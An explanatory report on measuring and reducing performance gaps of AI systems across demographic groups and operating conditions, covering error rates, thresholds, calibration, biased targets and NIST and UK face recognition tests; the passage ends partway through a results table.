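# Testing AI systems across populations and operating conditions: why performance differs and what reduces the differences

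## What does it mean for an AI system to work less well for some people?

Software that recognises faces, reads X-rays or screens online comments usually makes more mistakes for some people than for others. A system with a low error rate overall can have a much higher one for people who are a certain age or ethnicity, speak a certain language, have a certain illness, or are filmed by a badly placed camera. Researchers call this disparate performance. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of how developers and outsiders test AI systems, defines it as systematically unequal results across subpopulations, and traces it to sparse data, skewed datasets or choices in building the model. Testers usually look for it with disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance for each subgroup as well as on average. A subgroup is any part of the tested population whose members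 share a trait, such as women, people over 60, speakers of Polish or the patients of one hospital.

An average can almost entirely hide poor performance for a small group. Suppose a system answers correctly 97% of the time for 90% of its users and 77% of the time for the other 10%. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77, or 95%. A hospital that sees only this average can't tell that the system is wrong 23% of the time for one user in ten.

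The smaller a subgroup is, the less its errors affect the average. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on training methods, reports that blond men make up 1% of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs on which researchers train programs to recognise blond hair. A program could get every blond man wrong and still score 99%. Many researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst, alongside the average. In the example above it is 77%. The figure depends on which subgroups the tester separates. Someone who sorts the photographs only into men and women will not see the problem with blond men.

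### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most of these systems produce a score, such as the probability that a patient has a disease or a measure of how alike two faces are. Someone picks a threshold, and the system flags the patient or declares a match when the score is above it. The error is a false negative when a real case scores below the threshold and a false positive when a non-case scores above it.

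The table gives invented counts for 10,000 patients in the same proportions as the example above. One patient in ten in each group has the disease.

| | Group A (9,000) | Group B (1,000) | Everyone (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged (true positives) | 810 | 50 | 860 |
| Ill, missed (false negatives) | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Healthy, flagged (false positives) | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| Healthy, not flagged (true negatives) | 7,920 | 720 | 8,640 |
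| Accuracy | 8,730 / 9,000 = 97% | 770 / 1,000 = 77% | 95% |
| True positive rate | 810 / 900 = 90% | 50 / 100 = 50% | 86% |
| False positive rate | 180 / 8,100 = 2.2% | 180 / 900 = 20% | 4% |
| Share flagged | 990 / 9,000 = 11% | 230 / 1,000 = 23% | 12.2% |

The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the system catches. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. Medical papers usually report specificity instead, which is the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves unflagged, so a specificity of 94% means a false positive rate of 6%. Both groups have 180 false alarms, but group B has far fewer healthy people, so a healthy person there is nine times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

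Accuracy is a poor guide when cases are rare. A program that flagged nobody in the table would be 90% accurate but would catch no disease. Real models have a milder form of this problem. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to find enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. The model was 87% accurate, but its sensitivity was only 47%, meaning it missed more than half of the cases.

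Lowering a threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. So when two groups have different error rates, the model may be worse at telling cases from non-cases in one group, or it may be equally good in both while the single threshold falls at a different point in each group's distribution of scores. The AUC helps to distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random real case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the chest X-ray test, the AUC was almost the same for Black patients (0.86) and White patients (0.85). Yet at the threshold in use, the model caught 60% of cases among Black patients and 43% among White patients. Among patients without the condition, it gave false alarms to 11% of Black patients and 6% of White patients.

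Language can produce the other pattern. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing, mixed with harmless sentences that look hateful. The larger of two versions of Qwen3Guard, a screening model, had an AUC of 0.84 in English and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so no choice of threshold would make the model work well on the Hindi sentences.

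AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If a model is well calibrated, 20% of the people given a 20% risk should turn out to be cases. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women whose data were not used to develop it, ADNEX had a high AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold that doctors commonly use for advanced surgery. Calibration also needs to be checked by subgroup, because a model that overstates the risk in one group and understates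 it in another can look well calibrated overall.

When a face recognition system searches a database for a face, the two rates have their own names. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for an enrolled person that return that person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for someone who is not enrolled that return a candidate. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a test of 189 algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) note that nearly all such systems use one fixed threshold for everybody. Academic studies have often instead compared groups' misses after setting the false positive rate to the same value in each group, which in effect gives every group its own threshold and hides any difference in false positives. Grother and colleagues therefore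 recommend reporting both rates for each group at the threshold in use.

Evaluators also have to choose whether to express the gap as a difference or a ratio. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), allows either, so false match rates of 1% and 3% can be reported as two percentage points apart or a factor of three apart. The choice can change which problem looks worse. In the table above, group B's miss rate is 40 percentage points higher than group A's, and its false positive rate is about 18 points higher. Expressed as ratios, the miss rate is five times as high and the false positive rate nine times as high, which makes the false positives look worse.

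### Errors, decisions and harm

People who say that a system "works less well" for a group may mean that it has higher error rates for that group, that the group's members receive worse decisions, or that they suffer more harm as a result. A group can be worse off in one of these ways but not in the others.

A system can have the same error rates in two groups but flag different shares of them. For example, a test might catch 90% of cases and wrongly flag 5% of healthy people in both groups. If the disease affects 10% of one group and 30% of the other, the test will flag 13.5% of the first group and 30.5% of the second. A system could also flag 10% of each group but pick out ill people in one and healthy people in the other. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call equal shares of positive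 decisions demographic parity, and equal true and false positive rates equalized odds. ISO/IEC uses a third term, differential treatment, for handling people differently because of their group, such as running one model on men's faces and another on women's. Such treatment might widen or close a gap in error rates.

One company faced this choice when testing an AI system it sells to insurers. The system recommends whether to approve a treatment in advance or pass the request on for further review. According to *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), the company compared each recommendation with a human reviewer's determination, counted false approvals and unnecessary escalations as errors, and tested whether the total error rate differed between groups. It deliberately did not test for equal approval rates, which is defensible because groups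 may differ in what they ask for. But the total error rate combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. It could be the same for a group that received mostly wrongful approvals and a group that received mostly needless delays.

Harm depends on how serious the consequences of each error are, which error rates don't measure. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX caught 414 of 434 cancers and also flagged 164 of 460 benign tumours, a false positive rate of 36%. Van Calster and colleagues explain that doctors who choose this threshold accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer they operate on. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds ranging from 5%, or 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, to 40%, or three for every two cancers. If specialists disagree this much about one operation, ranking groups by how well a model works will often require a value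 judgement. The chest X-ray model caught a larger share of cases in Black patients than in White patients, but it also gave Black patients more false alarms. Deciding which group it served better requires weighing a missed enlarged heart against a needless follow-up. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a framework for spotting harm before development begins, plots a model's expected performance and the severity of its errors on separate axes.

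The two errors also tend to affect different people. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner has to try again, but if it accepts a stranger, the owner's security suffers. In a search for visa fraud, a false positive can lead to an innocent person being accused, detained or deported, while a false negative helps the fraudster and hurts the agency. Grother and colleagues note that in that case a higher false negative rate benefits the people in the database being searched. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), a guide to choosing fairness measures, suggests, as a rule of thumb, comparing groups by their false negatives where a system provides help and by their false positives where it punishes.

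The rule is harder to apply to a system that does both at once. Content moderation silences a speaker when it wrongly removes a harmless comment, and leaves the target of abuse exposed when it lets a hateful one through. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the larger Qwen3Guard model missed 77.1% of the hateful sentences in romanised Hindi, against 8.6% of those in English. It wrongly flagged 19.9% of the harmless Hindi sentences and 26.2% of the English ones, so comparing only wrongful flags would misleadingly suggest that it works better for Hindi speakers. Its makers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so these results are only weak evidence of how well it does that job.

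Equal error rates do not make a system fair, and an accurate model can still do harm if people use it badly.

### Why people and conditions belong in the same test

A subgroup's error rate changes with the operating conditions, meaning any feature of the setting in which the system runs, such as the camera, the lighting, the hospital, the size of the database, or the threshold. A face recognition system may identify a woman in daylight but miss her in a dark corridor, even though her demographic group is the same in both places.

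Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, generated artificial faces, made degraded copies with blur, low resolution, odd lighting or a turned head, and had an open face recognition program search for each copy in a database of 167 faces. Misses rose as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution, and the gaps between groups widened, with women and with Black and Asian faces missed more often. False positives, by contrast, were most common near the original image quality, and the gaps between groups shrank as quality fell. The faces were synthetic and another program assigned their race and sex, so the gaps may differ in size for real people. A tester who compared groups only on sharp portraits, and compared sharp with blurred images only for all groups combined, would not have found that the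 gaps changed with image quality. Black women had the most errors, which is a reason to look at intersectional subgroups, which are defined by two or more traits.

Conditions can also differ between groups when the equipment is the same. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 photographs from public records, all with consistent indoor lighting and a plain grey background. On a scale from 0 to 255, the average was 139 for African-American men and 188 for Caucasian men. The software gave different people higher similarity scores when their photographs were too dark or too bright. With one of the two programs tested, false matches among African-American women were 49% more common when both photographs were under-exposed than when both had medium brightness. Among Caucasian men, they were 166% more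 common when both were strongly over-exposed. Large differences between the groups remained at medium brightness, so lighting accounts for only part of the gap. Height can matter too. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running summary of the institute's tests, gives the example of a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people, who then appear at an angle and go unrecognised more often.

The group that a system misses most can change with the photographs. In the 2019 tests by Grother and colleagues, which included American police mugshots taken with a set-up meant to give good images of every race, systems missed white and African-American faces least often in the mugshots and Asian and American Indian faces more often. With lower-quality photographs from border crossings, they generally missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often. The groups do not correspond exactly,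 because the mugshots came with a record of race and the border photographs with a country of birth, but a buyer who read only the mugshot results could easily have misjudged which travellers a system would miss most.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. It can come from a new hospital or a new camera. It can also come from a change in the proportions of the same subgroups, which is called subpopulation shift. If group B in the table grew from a tenth of the patients to half, average accuracy would fall from 95% to 87% without any change in the model. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) judge models under subpopulation shift by their worst subgroup, since nobody knows in advance which subgroup will grow. One of their models identifies land use from satellite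 images. Although it learned from images of both the Americas and Africa, it was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa.

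## What causes error rates to differ between groups?

A system may make more mistakes for one group than for another for at least six reasons. The model may have learned from too few examples of the group, or it may receive worse images or measurements of its members. Information that predicts well for one group may predict badly for another. Developers may have trained the model to predict the wrong thing. The model may rely on a shortcut, or run in a setting unlike the one it learned from. More training data will fix some of these problems but not others, so it's worth finding out which is responsible.

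### Too few examples

Training adjusts a model to minimize its average error over all the training examples. A small group's errors have little effect on this average, just as they have little effect on an overall test score. If group B supplies 1% of the examples, cutting its error rate from 40% to 20% lowers the average by only 0.2 percentage points, about as much as cutting group A's from 5% to 4.8%. When different patterns suit the two groups, the model tends to learn the one that suits the larger group.

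A group can make up a very small share of the training data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on twelve datasets. In one of them, a collection of chest X-rays called CheXpert, the smallest group has 506 of the 167,093 training images, or 0.3%. In some of the other datasets, the test includes a group that doesn't appear in training, so the model can only apply what it learned from other groups.

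If scarcity causes a gap, adding examples should shrink it. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested this by adding selected chest X-rays from existing public data to a training set. The difference in AUC between groups shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the condition being detected. For Black patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, the team's measure of bias in the false negative rate fell by a third. Scarcity therefore seems to explain almost all of the gap for some conditions, but perhaps much less for others.

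### One threshold, two groups

In face recognition, NIST lists having too few training images of a group as a possible cause of false positives. An algorithm trained on few faces from one group may give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in that group. Because the same threshold is usually used for every group, more of those pairs will score above it and be wrongly matched.

Suppose the scores of non-matching pairs follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the mean is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. A group's false positive rate is the share of its curve above the threshold. A threshold of 2 is 2 standard deviations above group A's mean but only 1.5 above group B's.

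| Threshold | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 0.02 | 7.3 |

Raising the threshold makes the gap smaller and the ratio larger. The ratio grows because group A's curve falls proportionally faster. At a score of t, group B's curve is e^(0.5t − 0.125) times as high as group A's, or 2.4 times at a score of 2 and 6.5 times at a score of 4.

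Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 would cut group B's false positives from about 67,000 to 233 per million comparisons, and the gap between the two groups' error rates would almost disappear. But the ratio between those rates would rise. If the system made equally many comparisons in each group, group B's share of the false positives would grow from 75% to 88%. Testers need to report both figures, because the gap measures how many extra errors a group suffers and the ratio measures how unequally the errors fall.

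Very low error rates still matter when a system makes many comparisons. NIST tests for false positives at a threshold that gives an overall rate of 0.003%, which is also group A's rate at a threshold of 4. It notes that searching a database magnifies the differences if the affected group is present both in the database and among the people searched for. Suppose each search makes 10,000 independent comparisons with people from the same group. At a threshold of 4, 27% of searches in group A would return at least one false match, compared with 90% in group B. The ratio falls to 3.3, but the gap grows to 63 percentage points. Some search algorithms don't make separate comparisons, so NIST calls for testing database searches separately for those algorithms.

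### Poor images and measurements

Bad photographs mostly cause false negatives. A dark or tilted picture of someone looks less like a good picture of the same person, so the similarity score drops and may fall below the threshold. That is why systems miss very tall and very short people more often when nobody adjusts the camera. NIST adds that under-exposure can have the same effect for people with dark skin, and over-exposure for people with fair skin. Even an algorithm that worked equally well on good photographs of everyone would miss these people more often. False positives can occur even with perfect photographs, mainly because two people have similar facial anatomy.

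Medical measurements can also be less accurate for one group. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin. According to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026), differences in skin characteristics make its accuracy vary between racial groups, and the errors enter the health records that developers use to build models. If an oximeter reads too high for patients with dark skin, a model that relies on the reading will underestimate how ill they are. Testers could easily miss this error if their reference answers came from the same oximeter.

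### Predictors that carry less information for one group

Doctors use family history to judge a person's risk of cancer, but medical records contain better family histories for White patients than for others. A record may show no family history because no relative had cancer, because the doctor never asked, or because the patient didn't know.

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied the consequences using data on 77,836 adults, most of whom joined the study at community health centres in the southeastern United States. Of the Black participants, 5.9% reported a relative with colorectal cancer, compared with 8.4% of the White participants. Black participants were also more likely not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%), yet a slightly larger share of them developed the cancer within ten years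 (1.5% against 1.3%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.29).

A model that ignores race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. Zink and colleagues built one that treated a family history of cancer as raising the odds by 26%, which was too little for White participants and too much for Black participants. The model also underestimated Black participants' risk of cancer and overestimated White participants' risk. When the team added race and let the weight of family history differ by race, calibration improved for both groups. Black participants then made up 74% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66%. The new model could put less weight on poor family history data, but it still lacked good data, and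 the AUC for Black participants hardly changed, rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

Zink and colleagues regard under-reporting as an important cause of the difference, but it can't be the only one. If 15% of the Black participants had an affected relative but only 5.9% reported one, and a family history raised their odds of cancer by 74%, as it did for White participants, the apparent increase would still be about 62%. Some of the reported relatives may have had a different cancer, or family history may matter less in this group for other reasons.

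Adding race to a model also runs against the trend in American medicine. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from tools that use race. Zink and colleagues themselves warn that adding race may not help in other cases, such as when developers have trained the model to predict a biased target.

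### The wrong target

The best-known example of a biased target comes from a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

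Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The developers had not included race among the inputs. The problem arose because they had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year and treated the result as a measure of need. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer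 and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work even if they have insurance, and that discrimination by doctors or distrust of them may also reduce the care Black patients receive.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm did well at the task its developers set. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional evaluation would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and cleared the model for use.

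Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by simulation. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no algorithm could know in advance, so it probably overstates what a better target could have achieved.

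New models that the team trained on the hospital's data give a more realistic guide. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% were Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first. Doctors had the final say over who joined the programme, but they corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores.

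Obermeyer told a US Senate committee in written testimony (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024) that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He said the same problem affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need. He wants health programmes to pay only for algorithms whose developers disclose what the algorithms predict, so that nobody can sell a prediction of costs as a prediction of needs. He also discussed how far the industry has come since the 2019 study in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026).

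### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a reason for it. Yang and colleagues note that image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, textures or stray markings. For Waterbirds, one of their datasets, researchers pasted pictures of birds onto new backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show land birds on land and only 56 show water birds on land. A model can classify most of these images correctly from the background alone, but it will then mistake water birds on land for land birds.

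Yang and colleagues describe the effect of a shortcut as a multiplication. Suppose that a patient's lungs imply a 20% chance of disease, and that the hospital that supplied the training data used a portable X-ray machine for 40% of patients with lungs like these, but for 80% of those among them who had the disease. An X-ray from a portable machine then multiplies the 20% chance by 80/40, raising it to 40%. An X-ray from a fixed machine multiplies the 20% chance by 20/60, lowering it to about 7%.

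Both estimates are correct at that hospital. At another hospital, where the choice of machine doesn't depend on how ill patients are, the correct estimate is 20% in both cases. If the threshold were 10%, the model would miss every such patient whose X-ray came from a fixed machine. A group that mostly had X-rays on fixed machines would therefore have a higher false negative rate. Chest X-ray models can also use signs of a patient's age or race as shortcuts.

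### A change of setting

Moving a model to a new setting can cause errors even if the model has learned no shortcuts. Pfohl and colleagues show that whether it does depends on how people came to be in the training data. If a hospital treats unusually many old people, a model that takes age into account can still be accurate elsewhere, as long as people of the same age and condition have the same risk there. Data are much harder to correct for when a person's chance of being included depends on both their group and whether they are ill.

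For example, suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people with the same symptoms, of whom 100 have a disease. Everyone goes to hospital except 50 of the people with the disease in group B. The hospital's records will show a risk of 100/1,000, or 10%, in group A and 50/950, or 5.3%, in group B. A model trained on these records without information about people's groups would predict 150/1,950, or 7.7%, for everybody. A test on the same records would suggest that the model overestimates the risk in group B, but if a health service used it to screen the whole population, it would underestimate that group's true risk of 10%. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this kind of error from the records without knowing how they are biased.

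Koh and colleagues tested a satellite-image model that was much less accurate in Africa than in the Americas. The setting had also changed, because the test images were several years newer than the training images.

### Which gaps more data can close

Adding data helps most when the model has seen too few examples of a group. Even then, equal numbers may not be enough if the group's members also vary more than those of other groups. In that case, Gulamali and colleagues recommend collecting new examples from that group alone. They recommend balanced sampling when the group is only scarce in the data.

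More data can also weaken a shortcut, but only if the new examples don't follow the association it relies on. Adding pictures of water birds on land would help, but 10,000 more images in the old proportions would not. When the setting changes, developers need examples from the new setting, including examples of people the old data left out.

A larger dataset will not correct a model that is trained to predict the wrong thing. With more patients, the health-cost algorithm would only have become better at predicting costs. More records of the same kind also cannot restore the detail missing from a dark photograph or the cancers missing from a family history. Collecting that kind of missing information requires better cameras, better oximeters and more careful interviews. Even then, error rates may differ because a disease is more common in one group than another, without any fault in the model.

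Gulamali and colleagues designed a method, AEquity, to help developers decide whether to collect more data or change the label the model predicts. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct a sample of records from each group. It then uses how quickly the reconstructions improve as the sample grows to estimate how many records the model needs to learn about that group. If the estimates differ for two groups with the same label, the label may mean different things in each group.

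The team tried AEquity on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data. When the target was total cost, the estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. When the target was the number of active chronic conditions, they did not differ significantly. This agrees with Obermeyer and colleagues' findings, but the team already knew which target was biased, so the result is only limited evidence that AEquity could identify a bad target that nobody suspected.

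## How large are the differences in face recognition?

The rate at which face recognition systems fail to match two photographs of the same person usually differs between groups by less than a factor of three, but the rate at which they wrongly match different people can differ between some groups by a factor of 10 or even more than 100. These differences vary greatly between algorithms. On good photographs, the best algorithms make so few errors that testers can't find any difference between groups.

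Face recognition has two main uses. A phone or passport gate compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Testers call the false positive rate for these comparisons the false match rate. A police search compares one photograph with a whole database.

### The first large tests

Much of the public debate began with *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. According to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the most-cited result of this kind is that two programs got the sex of Black women wrong nearly 35% of the time. Grother and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 report for NIST that the programs classified single faces and did not compare faces to see whether they belonged to the same person. Many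 people nevertheless took the result as evidence about face recognition.

Grother and colleagues tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

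In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people born in East Asia and in West and East Africa, and least common among people born in Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had more false positives than men across algorithms and types of photograph, although sex made less difference than race. Rates were also higher for children and old people than for middle-aged adults.

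NIST also tested searches of a database of 1.6 million mugshots. It reported more false positives for African American women, but not with every algorithm. The algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate, and for some of them NIST could not detect any difference in false positives.

### How the industry reads these results

The Security Industry Association, a trade body, argues that people exaggerate the problem by quoting ratios. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and 0.01% for White men. The rate for Black women was ten times that for White men, but still only one in a thousand. Of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots, only four had a false match rate above 1% for any race or sex.

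This argument is good when a system compares two photographs, but weaker when it searches a database. The association notes that small databases, such as the 250 passengers on a flight, limit false positives. But if a system ran at the threshold in NIST's example and all 250 passengers were Black women, a Black woman who wasn't booked on the flight would match at least one of them 22% of the time (1 − 0.999^250). The same figure for a White man and 250 White men would be 2.5%. Operators usually raise the threshold for larger databases, which reduces both figures.

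*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by the American technology think tank ITIF, points to 17 of the most accurate one-to-one algorithms, which had false-negative rates of at most 0.49% for Black women and 0.85% for White men. These rates are low, but NIST had found much larger gaps in false positives. ITIF also acknowledges that most of the algorithms worked better on men and on people with lighter skin.

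The Security Industry Association, a trade group, counts six suppliers whose search algorithms have no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups, including suppliers to the FBI and to US Customs and Border Protection. This shows that large gaps are avoidable, although only the people whose photographs those algorithms process benefit.

The association also questions some of the most extreme results. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia but 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia. The association describes Ethiopia's largest ethnic group as closely related to Somalis, and suspects that the gap comes from differences in photography or mistakes in the records. For example, if a database lists one person under two names, a tester will count a correct match between that person's photographs as a false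 one. Such mistakes could inflate some of the ratios, but they are unlikely to explain a pattern that appears across many countries and several sets of photographs.

Its last argument is that trained people check the matches. Grother and colleagues agree that differences in false positive rates don't matter when a system always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, because every search for someone who isn't in the database returns 50 wrong people. The result then depends on how well the reviewers do. The association also wrote that American police had used the technology for more than a decade without any example of it contributing to a mistaken arrest. That claim no longer holds, and in *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk about the state of the technology, Grother includes the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. He stresses how hard people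 find it to compare photographs of strangers. He also cites the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission banned the company from using such systems for five years.

### What newer algorithms achieve

NIST still tests new algorithms and publishes the results for each group. To measure false matches, it compares good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It calculates the false match rate for each of 50 groups (five regions, five age groups and both sexes) and divides the highest rate by the lowest. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.003%. To measure misses, NIST compares portraits with poorer photographs from airport immigration desks, at a threshold that gives a false match rate of 0.001%.

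Some fairly recent algorithms still have very large gaps. Grother cites one that Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. It wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, but only 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. The rate for the older Nigerian women was about 220 times the rate for the Polish men.

High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee small gaps between demographic groups. To address whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased, Grother reports results for one that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. Among groups from six countries, its highest false match rate was about 1 in 150, or 220 times its overall rate. Accuracy has improved considerably since NIST's 2019 report, but Grother says false match rates still vary by demographic group for most algorithms submitted since then.

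The range is similar for searches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide to its tests on a database of about 350,000 people, describes an algorithm whose false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times its rate for East European women. In another example, the rate for West African women is 19 times as high. With a better algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women.

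These ratios depend partly on how many people from each group are in the database. It contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so an East Asian woman has 3.4 times as many people of her own group to be confused with. If false positives rise in proportion to a group's size, the algorithm with the 200-fold difference is about 60 times as likely to confuse two East Asian women as two East European women. The database contains only 10,675 West African women, so the same adjustment raises their ratio from 19 to about 50.

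The measured difference also depends on the photographs used. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested several systems on FairFace, a collection of photographs of real people. One system's false match rate was highest for Indian faces and lowest for White faces, with a ratio of 8.7. A different cut-off for duplicate photographs raised the ratio to 15.7. For seven open systems, the ratio between the highest and lowest groups was only 2.8 to 3.6. On another collection, RFW, ratios ranged from 6 to 19. A ratio from one test is therefore a poor predictor of the ratio in another, even if the threshold stays the same.

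Miss rates can differ greatly with age. Grother reports a test of a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm on a database of 1.6 million travellers. When the algorithm searched for people who had enrolled as young teenagers, using photographs taken ten years later, it missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. It worked best for people aged 30 to 60, whose faces change more slowly.

NIST also tests programs that estimate a person's age from a photograph, a separate task from recognition. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest algorithms had smaller errors and smaller gaps between groups in the May 2026 results. Innovatrics, for instance, reduced its average error for East African men and women to less than 3.5 years. But Entrust's Onfido algorithm still had a higher false negative rate for males (12.8%) than for females (6.0%),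 although both rates were among the lowest NIST had recorded.

### The software behind the UK Police National Database

In 2025 the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested two face recognition algorithms for the Home Office, the country's interior ministry. Trained operators in all police forces use one of them, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, to search the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025). The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results.

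The test used photographs of 401 people whom London's Metropolitan Police had recruited in 2022, mostly through agencies for actors and extras. Some of the photographs were custody-style portraits, and others were selfies or ordinary snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The laboratory searched for these people in a reference set of about 180,000 images, almost all police custody photographs. The set contained about 30,000 images for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). The person was in the reference set in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

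With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and was almost perfect for every group. But it would also have returned candidates for everyone who wasn't in the reference set. The table gives the results at four thresholds.

| Threshold | FPIR: White | FPIR: Asian | FPIR: Black | TPIR: White | TPIR: Asian | TPIR: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
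| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |

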